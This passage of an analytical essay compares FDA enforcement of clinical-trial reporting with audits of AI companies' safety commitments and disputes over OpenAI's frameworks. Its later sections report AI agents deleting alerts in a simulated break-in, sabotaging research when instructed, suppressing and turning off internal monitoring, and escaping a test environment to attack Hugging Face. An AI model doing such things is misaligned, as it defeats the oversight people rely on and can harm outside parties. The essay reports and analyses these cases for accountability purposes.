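| Ocugen | July 2021 | April 2022 | 9 | August 2022 |
| Light Sciences Oncology | February 2022 | July 2023 | 17 | November 2023 |
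| FADOI Foundation | September 2023 | December 2024 | 15 | September 2025 |
| An investigator at Fox Chase Cancer Center | December 2024 | August 2025 | 8 | None by July 2026 |
| Mezzion Pharma | December 2023 | January 2026 | 25 | None by July 2026 |

The median wait between the two letters was about 11 months, although the FDA tells recipients that it will look again after 30 days. The dates of the closing letters make sponsors' responses to the Notices look slower than they were, because the FDA writes these letters only when it is satisfied. The first three recipients submitted their results within a month of the Notice but waited four to ten months for the closing letter.

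### One trial, December 2019 to September 2025

The FADOI Foundation, a medical organization in Rome, ran a trial of the blood thinner apixaban in cancer patients with clots in their veins. The trial's dates show how the process works when a sponsor is neither hiding nor finishing the job:

- **December 2019:** The trial ended. Results were due a year later.
- **September 22, 2023:** The FDA sent a Pre-Notice, 33 months after the deadline.
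- **November 8, 2023:** FADOI had entered results in the registry's submission system by this date, but it never completed the last steps to submit them.
- **December 19, 2024:** After what the FDA's *Notice of Noncompliance* (2024) calls "extensive email correspondence", the agency made its formal finding. It also faulted FADOI for failing to update its contact details.
- **September 30, 2025:** The agency wrote that FADOI appeared to have addressed the issues. The closing letter, FDA (2025), does not mention a penalty.

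The FDA could have begun charging daily fines in January 2025. If FADOI had corrected the violation only on the day of the closing letter, the maximum total fine would have been about $3.9 million. FADOI probably submitted earlier, to allow for the registry's quality review, so the real maximum was lower.

Duchesnay's case began the same way. The company ran a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents and had entered results by June 2022 but not submitted them. The FDA sent a Pre-Notice in March 2026 and a Notice in October. A company that wanted to conceal its results would be unlikely to enter them in a government database, so both cases support the view that inertia causes many of the gaps.

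When the FADOI Notice appeared, the law firm Morgan Lewis suggested in *Clinicaltrials.gov* (2025) that it might signal more enforcement. The FDA issued only two more Notices in the next 13 months, compared with three in 2021.

### What recipients did after a Pre-Notice

The FDA did not publish its Pre-Notices until December 2023. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used freedom of information law to obtain all 58 that the agency had issued from 2013 through April 29, 2021. One concerned a missing registration and 57 concerned missing results. By August 17, 2021, more than 90% of those 57 recipients had reported the missing information. Recipients who submitted results did so a median of about three weeks after the letter.

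Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a nonprofit that campaigns for access to medicines, also reports over 90% compliance in *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States*. This is the same finding from the same letters, and Ramachandran is president of UAEM's board. In April 2023, after sending 92 Pre-Notices, the FDA told Congress that over 90% of recipients had submitted the required information, as had every recipient of a Notice. Most of those 92 letters were also in the 2021 study, so the FDA's figure adds only modest confirmation.

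A trial of the leukemia drug duvelisib shows how quickly a letter can get a company to submit overdue results. The results were due in June 2021. The FDA wrote to the company responsible, Secura Bio, on November 22, 2022, and the company submitted them 24 days later. Registry staff sent them back for corrections, and they became public in February 2023.

Ramachandran and colleagues had no comparison group, but chance is unlikely to explain such fast responses. In the Paris experiment, 14% of sponsors who received no email posted results within six months. At that rate, about 2% would post in any three-week period, whereas nearly half of the Pre-Notice recipients reported results within three weeks. The two sets of trials differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

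We can be much less sure that 90% of all late sponsors would respond if the FDA wrote to them, because the agency did not choose recipients at random. FDA staff check confidential files before writing, so nearly everyone who gets a Pre-Notice owes results. Most of the letters went to companies, which usually have someone whose job is dealing with the FDA. Many of those companies were small biotechnology firms that will need the agency's approval for a product. None of the letters went to a federal agency, although government sponsors had the lowest on-time rate in the 2020 audit by DeVito and colleagues. The FDA also closes some cases without results, for instance when the company no longer exists, and there may be many more such companies among the sponsors it has never contacted.

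The 90% figure could be too low a guide, because the FDA may have been writing to sponsors that were unusually reluctant to report. In the 2020 audit, companies that missed the deadline were less likely than other sponsors to report later. Ramachandran could not work out how the FDA chose which sponsors to write to. "There really wasn't any kind of rhyme or reason," she told Craven (2021) for *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*.

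The follow-up periods also varied widely. Recipients of the 2013 and 2014 letters had about seven years to report before the researchers checked, and some might have reported without one.

In *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, UAEM researchers Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues (2024) later studied 32 cases for which the FDA had released its correspondence. They found that sponsors complied sooner when the FDA had written to them sooner. The researchers sensibly recommend sending letters sooner, but the correlation may arise because sponsors of older trials have lost the staff and files they need. The correspondence also shows that recipients didn't always understand the deadline. One planned to submit results in two months and asked the FDA whether that counted as "promptly".

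### The arithmetic of deterrence

In the standard account of deterrence, a sponsor weighs the cost of complying against the expected penalty for not complying, which is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size. Fagan estimates that reporting one trial costs about $5,000 and that a year of maximum daily fines would total about $5.5 million. A sponsor that cares only about money should therefore report if it thinks the chance of such a fine is higher than about 1 in 1,100 (5,000 ÷ 5,500,000).

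At 40 letters a year for 5,650 overdue trials, an overdue sponsor that has not heard from the FDA has about a 0.7% chance of receiving a Pre-Notice in a given year. If one arrives, the sponsor can submit its results then and pay nothing. Its expected fine for waiting is close to zero, so the threat of a fine gives it almost no reason to report on time.

The calculation changes once the letter arrives. If about 90% of the 232 recipients complied, roughly 23 did not, and the FDA had issued Notices to eight, or about a third of those. Suppose a recipient assumes that it has a one-in-three chance of a Notice if it ignores the Pre-Notice, and that the FDA would fine only one in a hundred of the sponsors that also ignored a Notice. With a year's maximum fine, its expected penalty is

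1/3 × 1/100 × $5.5 million ≈ $18,000,

which is more than three times the cost of reporting. The one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess. Nobody can estimate it well from the record, because the sponsors in the six closed cases eventually complied. Still, the example shows how a letter can move a sponsor even though the FDA has never fined anyone. A very small chance of a fine is enough when the fine is a thousand times the cost of the work.

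Fines are probably not the main reason the letters work. If most late sponsors are disorganized rather than secretive, a letter works by bringing the missing results to someone's attention. Some companies may not even know they have to report, according to Hogan Lovells lawyers cited in Al-Faruque (2026), *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. Publicity may also matter. After the first Notice of Noncompliance, NIH labeled Acceleron's registry entry "FDAAA 801 Violation", where any investor or patient could see it. One specialist quoted in CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance* thinks the agency has to rely on voluntary compliance, selective enforcement and the resulting publicity because it cannot police every trial.

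These measures would do little to deter a sponsor with a strong reason to hide a result. If publishing a failed trial would cost a company $100 million in sales, the FDA would need about 18 years of maximum fines to match the loss. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a developer that saves more than that by breaking its safety framework could still profit, even if it were certain to be fined.

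### The petition and the FDA's reply

In February 2023 UAEM asked the FDA to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year, issue more Notices to sponsors that ignored a Pre-Notice, and fine those that still refused to comply. Its *Citizen Petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines North America* (2023), which a Columbia Law School clinic prepared, also asked the FDA to prioritize NIH-funded trials of approved drugs and to publish every Pre-Notice.

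UAEM argued that sponsors comply when the FDA writes to them, but that it rarely does. It pointed to 43 trials in children with no results on the registry or in journals. Robert Califf, the commissioner it was petitioning, had himself complained in 2021, before his second term as commissioner, that neither the FDA nor NIH had used its power to fine sponsors or withhold grants.

UAEM weakened its argument by claiming that the FDA had failed to collect $46 billion in fines. Almost none of that money was ever legally due, because daily fines begin only when a sponsor has left a violation uncorrected for 30 days after a Notice, and the FDA had issued just five Notices when UAEM made the claim.

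The agency replied a year later, in FDA (2024). It agreed to publish the Pre-Notices, and had already done so in December 2023, but rejected the quota and the demand for fines. Its reasons were mostly practical:

- Fining a sponsor takes a great deal of work. The FDA must prove the violation by a preponderance of the evidence, line up documents and witnesses, and offer a hearing before an administrative law judge. The sponsor can then appeal to a departmental board and after that to a federal court.
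- No software can reliably tell which trials the law covers, so staff have to read confidential files one trial at a time. The same people have other work that may matter more to public health, such as evaluating inspection reports.
- The agency's aim is voluntary compliance, and all five recipients of Notices had resolved their cases.
- Courts generally leave the decision whether to bring an enforcement case to the agency.

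The FDA also defended giving priority to trials of unapproved products, arguing that doctors can already read the labels and the FDA's reviews of approved ones. UAEM wanted trials of approved drugs to come first because far more patients take those drugs. The FDA is probably right that a missing result does more harm when nothing else about the product is public, but its argument doesn't apply to trials that a company ran after approval, whose results may appear in neither the label nor the reviews.

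The FDA's reply is weakest on deterrence. The agency explained why a fine costs more than it is worth in a single case, but did not consider whether one well-publicized fine would prompt other sponsors to report. If it did, even an expensive case could be worth bringing. The agency has also declined to use its strongest leverage over drug companies, the power to withhold approval. It told Congress in 2023 that missing registry results would not stop it from approving a product. UAEM argues that the law requires compliance before approval.

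NIH has less direct authority over companies than the FDA does, but it has gone slightly further with its own grantees. UAEM reports that in April 2023 NIH withheld approval of new research from two investigators who had not posted results on time. A commentator in *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, Public Citizen's newsletter on drug safety, was "very skeptical" that voluntary compliance would be enough.

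### The 2020 ruling on older trials

While the FDA was sending few letters, a court increased the number of trials whose results had to be reported. The Final Rule had exempted trials that finished before it took effect in January 2017 if the FDA had not yet approved the product when the trial ended. These included many of the trials that companies had used to win approval. In December 2018 a Yale Law School clinic sued on behalf of two researchers, Charles Seife and Peter Lurie. In February 2020 a federal judge ruled in *Seife v. HHS* that the 2007 law required those results to be reported once the FDA had approved the product. Trials from that period are still exempt if the FDA has never approved the product.

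UAEM credits its own published rankings and the lawsuit for rapid improvement at American universities. Columbia went from 16.7% compliance in 2019 to 100% in 2021, and Northwestern from 30% to 100%. But UAEM counted trials since 2017 and the ruling concerned older ones, so the ruling did not change the reporting requirements for the trials UAEM counted. The publicity around the case may have helped.

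The ruling also made enforcement harder. The FDA was already reading files by hand, and its work now included up to a decade of old trials, some run by companies that have since closed or merged. Ramachandran and colleagues point out that Congress gave neither the FDA nor NIH new money to enforce the 2007 law.

### The messages of March 2026

On March 30, 2026, the FDA contacted more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. The Pre-Notices it had sent over 13 years covered fewer than a tenth as many trials. According to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), most of the institutions had never heard from the agency about their duty to report results.

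The FDA described the messages as an extra step before it considers further action, and they contain no formal findings. That may explain how the agency could send so many after saying two years earlier that staff had to check each trial by hand. A message to a sponsor whose trial turns out to be exempt does little harm, but a mistaken Notice would be a public accusation of breaking the law.

Neither the FDA nor outside researchers have published a count of how many recipients then posted results. Estimates based on the two earlier studies differ widely. If the recipients behaved like the sponsors in the Paris experiment, about 720 of the 3,000 trials would have had results by the end of September, including about 420 that would have had them without any message. If they behaved like the recipients of Pre-Notices, the total would be about 2,700. An increase that large would be obvious in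 the public tracker, but the 300 extra sets of results in the first case could go unnoticed among the trials that fall due each month.

If the response to the messages is disappointing, the FDA's next steps would show whether it is willing to escalate. Foley & Lardner notes that Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the messages, had left the post by June. The agency issued a Notice to Duchesnay in October, so it was still pursuing individual cases after he left, but that case began with a Pre-Notice two weeks before the mass mailing.

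## Audits of AI companies' safety commitments

The audits of trial sponsors started from a list of trials with a due date for each. Nobody keeps such a list for AI companies, which make their promises in prose, often without dates. Auditors have had to turn the promises into yes-or-no questions, check whether a promised document exists, or ask experts for grades.

### The White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest audit of those commitments. The researchers, from Stanford, Harvard and Brown, scored 16 companies. Seven had signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording. For instance, the commitment to protect model weights became three questions about secure storage,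 a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

They then searched for anything the companies had published by the end of 2024 that answered each question, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing would have agreed about half the time, so the pledges were evidently hard to interpret.

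The mean score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%).

| Pledge | Questions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark or label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
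| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two different means for the last pledge. Its introduction reports 17% and names 11 companies with a score of zero, including the software company Palantir. Its detailed score sheet gives Palantir full marks, which leaves ten zeros and raises the mean to 23%. The overall mean rounds to 53% either way.

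The scoring was also inconsistent for pledges that didn't apply to a company. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking, while companies that mostly don't build models got zeros for not showing how they protect model weights. Without the four watermarking questions, the overall mean score drops to about 47%.

A company that scored zero on part of its pledge may still have kept it, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Only Anthropic and Palantir got credit for an insider threat program, yet it is hard to believe that Google and Microsoft have none. Companies have decent security reasons for not describing such programs, and they never promised to. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that companies can disclose more than they do, since at least one company satisfied every question about model weights.

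A trial with no posted results is different, because the sponsor's legal duty is to post them. Once an auditor has ruled out exemptions and certified delays, the missing results are themselves the violation. Among the White House pledges, only the one on public reporting works this way. The researchers found published safety evaluations for the main models of five of the 16 companies. All five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose only other member at the time was Microsoft. As with trial sponsors, the companies with the most practice did best, although some of the ten companies outside the Forum may have had no model that the pledge covered.

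The scoring was generous in some respects. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its work with two child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. But the researchers rejected several of the companies' claims. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers counted this as public reporting instead. Salesforce cited its reward program for people who find security flaws, but didn't say that the program covered its AI systems.

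The study also lacks a baseline. A company that already tested its models in 2022 scored the same as one that started because of the pledge, so the 53% doesn't measure how much the pledges changed companies' behavior.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul pledge is easier to audit because it required companies to publish a document by the Paris summit of February 10–11, 2025. Four companies have since joined the original sixteen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, records what each company published.

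| Outcome | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Finished framework by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Draft by the deadline, finished version in August 2025 | xAI | |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | |
| Nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

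About 55% of the signatories published a framework on time, and 60% had published one by the end of 2025. DeVito and colleagues found that 41% of trials reported results on time and 64% reported them at any time. The similarity shouldn't be given much weight, because the AI figures cover only 20 companies and one promise, and two more frameworks would have added ten percentage points. Trial sponsors eventually reported about two-fifths of their overdue results, but of the nine AI companies without a finished framework at the deadline, only xAI had one ten months later.

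*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the same eight failures and notes that they include all three Chinese signatories. At least two of the eight, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), were still missing in mid-2026.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the Seoul deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. It then set itself a deadline of May 10, 2025 for the final version and missed that too, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. xAI's finished framework (2025) is dated August 20, more than three months after its own deadline and more than six after the Seoul one.

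In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch objected that the published framework's only limit for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, was that the model lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. He thought the test had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

The Midas Project (2025) graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline and concluded that ten had not fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six of them got an F, the same number as had no qualifying framework on METR's list. The other four, including Meta and xAI, had published something that the group considered incomplete. The count of ten therefore depends partly on judgments of quality, which companies could dispute, unlike the fact that Mistral published nothing. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

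### What the frameworks lacked

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 published frameworks against nine elements, including the thresholds and halting conditions that the Seoul pledge called for:

- All 12 described safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and a process for updating the framework.
- Eleven covered the security of model weights. Naver's did not.
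- Nine set capability thresholds. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not.
- Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.
- Nine set out when or how often the company would test its models.
- Seven committed the company to testing in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. This matters because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe.

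Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contained all nine elements. So only six of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul pledge had a framework that covered everything it asked for. METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a single vague sentence could count.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, did try to measure quality in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the same 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The scores were low. They acknowledge that this may be natural in a young field, and aviation did have decades to develop its rules. But the field's youth is a weaker excuse for their other finding, that many commitments are too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company kept them.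 Trial auditors face the same problem when a sponsor registers "safety" as its main outcome without saying how it will measure it, but the Final Rule's standard fields make this less common.

### Models released without a report

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a model card (its name for a system card). Google had promised at the White House to publish reports on its most powerful models, and had made similar promises to the G7 countries and in Seoul. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google still had not published one a week later. It published a model card later that month.

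Nolan and Kahn called this an apparent violation. That assumes the pledges required a report at the time of release, which is the natural reading, since a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model. But the White House text set no deadline, so Google could say it hadn't missed one. Trial sponsors can't make that argument, because the law sets a deadline for them. Google also didn't answer when Fortune asked whether it had given the model to British or American government testers, although in Seoul it had promised to explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments.

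Other companies released models with late or missing reports, and their explanations varied.

| Model | Report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research, early 2025 | Weeks after release | None given |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Weeks after release | Testing was complete and the report was coming |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None at release | "Not a frontier model" |
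| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | None at release | None given |
| Google's Deep Think update, February 2026 | No new report | Tests of the underlying model still applied |

The GPT-4.1 explanation quoted in *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* shows why it matters who decides which models a promise covers. The FDA decides whether a trial is covered, sometimes using confidential files, but OpenAI decided whether its own model was covered. OpenAI may well have been right, because the White House pledges covered only models more powerful than those already available.

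Grok 4 is a clearer failure because xAI released it with no safety reports (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Nolan noted that Musk had long warned about the dangers of AI. xAI published its first model card in August 2025, along with its finished framework.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. When The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. It then said it had done further safety tests, which it didn't publish. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with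 a model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated mode had already been running on that newer model. The timing and the jump in performance fit her inference, but Google hasn't confirmed it.

An auditor can't calculate a compliance rate from these cases, because journalists and watchdogs wrote about the releases that went wrong and nobody counted the others. Calculating one would require a list of all significant releases, with a report date for each. Since January 2026 California has required a transparency report with each new frontier model, so a late report can now be illegal, and critics have already alleged breaches of the law.

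### Scorecards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, publishes the best-known scorecard. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. FLI's staff collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026 and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and FLI averaged the grades.

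| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Seoul pledge, according to FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Published, mostly implemented |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Published, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Published, implementation in progress |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Published, mostly implemented |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Not signed |
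| xAI | F | D | Published, implementation in progress |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | F | F | Signed, not published |

The last column comes closest to measuring whether companies do what they publish, but its evidence is the weakest in the Index. FLI describes Anthropic's framework as mostly implemented because Anthropic said so in its survey response. The institute states that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Four of the nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) didn't answer the survey.

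Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) judged the companies' conduct more harshly than the companies did, describing a persistent gap between published frameworks and practice. Their examples were mostly things that auditors can see from outside, such as missing independent oversight and thresholds that nobody can measure. In the 2026 edition, they added that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. This finding concerns changes to the text of commitments, which are much like outcome switches in a trial registry entry.

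Mistral objected that the Index penalizes companies that release their models' weights. It told Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that its customers choose their own safety controls, and that models anyone can examine are a check on a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe. The objection has some merit, since some indicators assume that the developer controls how people use the model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral failed to publish a framework it had promised. Meta and Nvidia have also released open-weight models, and both published their frameworks.

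Axios also pointed out that several panelists are prominent campaigners on AI risk, and that FLI has long called for aggressive action. The choice of indicators supports this concern. One records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which none of the companies had promised to do, and another records whether it answered FLI's survey. A grade therefore depends both on whether a company keeps its promises and on whether it makes promises the panel likes. Z.ai ranks above xAI overall, although xAI has published the framework it promised and Z.ai hasn't.

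Grades also change with the method. Since December, four companies' overall grades have fallen and one has risen, but FLI had also added two indicators and a panelist. I would trust the order at the top more than the letter grades. Wang and colleagues, using yes-or-no questions and evidence from 2024, also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta. Both rankings may mainly reflect how much each company publishes.

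### Trackers

Trackers follow individual documents and changes, and more closely resemble the Oxford team's count of overdue trials. The Midas Project's Watchtower site logs changes to companies' safety policies and what the group considers violations. METR's index, *Published company policies*, includes superseded versions and lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, at least four of them from 2026. Without a government archive like the trial registry's, outsiders depend on companies and a few nonprofits to keep the old texts.

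Nobody has automated this work as the Oxford team did, partly because the documents lack standard fields like the registry's. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. A program can't easily tell that a test for biological weapons is missing when each developer may put such tests under a different heading.

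Coverage is also uneven across products. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Only four of the agents had their own system cards. The researchers worry that developers document the underlying model but say little about the agent built on it, even though planning, tools and memory can create new risks. A company could publish a thorough system card on time for every model and still leave the products people use largely undocumented.

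### From documents to conduct

Auditors without inside access to a company can check whether a promised document exists, when it appeared if someone recorded the date, and which topics and models it covers. These checks take little effort and have caught failures. For example, they showed that Mistral never published its framework.

These auditors can't observe most of what a framework promises. Suppose a developer promises to use its best techniques to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons before releasing it. A reader of the system card can confirm that it reports such a test, but can't tell whether the testers used their best techniques, how they handled a borderline result, or whether staff were using the model internally before the test began. The company could break its promise in any of these ways and still get a perfect score on an audit of its documents.

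Trial auditors had trouble checking the accuracy of journal articles until they compared them with FDA reviews, which were written by people who had seen the underlying data. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent is the few outside reviews in which the company gave the reviewers inside access.

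## Disputed cases and rewritten frameworks at AI companies

Since January 1, 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework may also be breaking California law. The first accusation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project said OpenAI had breached its framework with a February release. The group later made the same accusation about three more releases between June and September. California sued OpenAI in November, but over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents and under much older laws.

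### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

The disputed text was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rates models by how much they could contribute to severe harm in areas such as cyberattacks. It called for special safeguards on models rated "High" for cybersecurity, to stop the models themselves from misbehaving, for example by deceiving their overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

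On February 5 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) calls it the company's most capable coding agent to date. The model succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 break-in scenarios on simulated networks, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a High level of ability. To limit misuse by customers, the company said it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored for risky use, sent some risky requests to a weaker model, and invited people doing high-risk security work to apply for trusted access.

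The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the safeguards directed at the model's own conduct. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company had explained in the system card that it required these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

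OpenAI used two standards of proof for one model. It rated cyber ability as High because it could not rule that level out, but treated autonomy as absent because the model had not demonstrated it. If it had applied the cyber standard to autonomy too, it would have struggled to justify leaving out the safeguards without a definitive test.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulated break-in, the model set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task. It was following OpenAI's instruction to act as an attacker, but the extra safeguards were meant for models that can do this kind of thing. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave it a mean score of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotaging AI research when instructed to, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo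 warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on what a model cannot do, as OpenAI's defense did. However, Apollo found little covert deception, and the security firm Irregular reported that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The second criticism is harder to answer because OpenAI published its reading when it released the model, after testing it. A trial sponsor might similarly explain in the final paper that a registered outcome had always meant something narrower. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held its reading before it saw the results.

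The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has not announced any finding on GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

### The missing risk tiers, September 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that California's SB 53 requires. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation (such as large influence campaigns), and loss of control, where people cannot direct or shut down a model. For most of these risks, OpenAI defined three tiers, with Tier 3 the most dangerous.

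The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier for any category. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that The Midas Project alleged OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53 at least three times. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that companies may choose their own rules but must then follow them.

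OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices matched particular regulations. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra contained ratings under the Preparedness Framework.

The wording of OpenAI's commitment is looser than the promise the accusation is based on, which is to assign each new model a tier in all four categories and publish it.

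| Alleged promise | What OpenAI wrote | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Every new model gets a tier | It uses tiers to estimate risk "where appropriate and practicable" | OpenAI decides when to assign one |
| The tiers cover all four categories | It defined tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and none for manipulation. It called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. | For manipulation there is no tier to assign |
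| OpenAI publishes the tier | It publishes "details" of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" | It must publish something, but the tier can stay private |
| Each tier brings its own safeguards, as Forlini reported | It applies "appropriate safety mitigations" | No particular safeguard follows from any tier |

Under this text, leaving out the tiers probably wasn't a breach. The narrower accusation, that OpenAI published no details of a loss-of-control assessment, is stronger. OpenAI committed to publishing details when a model launches, without the qualifier "where practicable", and said loss of control is one of the risks it currently estimates. If it published no details of such an assessment anywhere, it broke its own rule. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not include an assessment for loss of control, and OpenAI's statement to Fortune did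 not identify any published details of one. SB 53 separately requires a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model.

The missing tier hardly matters for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated Astra "critical" under the Preparedness Framework, and that level describes much the same abilities as Tier 3 in the new document. Readers have no comparable rating for loss of control, which soon became more important. In early October, OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's description of Tier 2 for loss of control includes a model that finds and exploits gaps in monitoring systems. If OpenAI had published a tier for the models it released that summer, readers could have compared it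 with what happened later.

The Frontier Governance Framework also made it harder to bring a complaint like the one in February, when the Midas Project treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding. OpenAI has since defined the new document as its framework under SB 53. It describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, including where its practices exceed the law's requirements. The new framework has no equivalent of the rule requiring extra safeguards for models with High cyber ability. If OpenAI repeated its February conduct today, it could argue that it had departed at most from a voluntary policy. A court might disagree, because OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices.

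Anthropic separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones before OpenAI did. In December 2025, it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and said that its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. So a change to either company's best-known safety policy doesn't necessarily change the text that California can enforce.

### Why SB 53 did not reach the Hugging Face attack

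In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and they accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it began.

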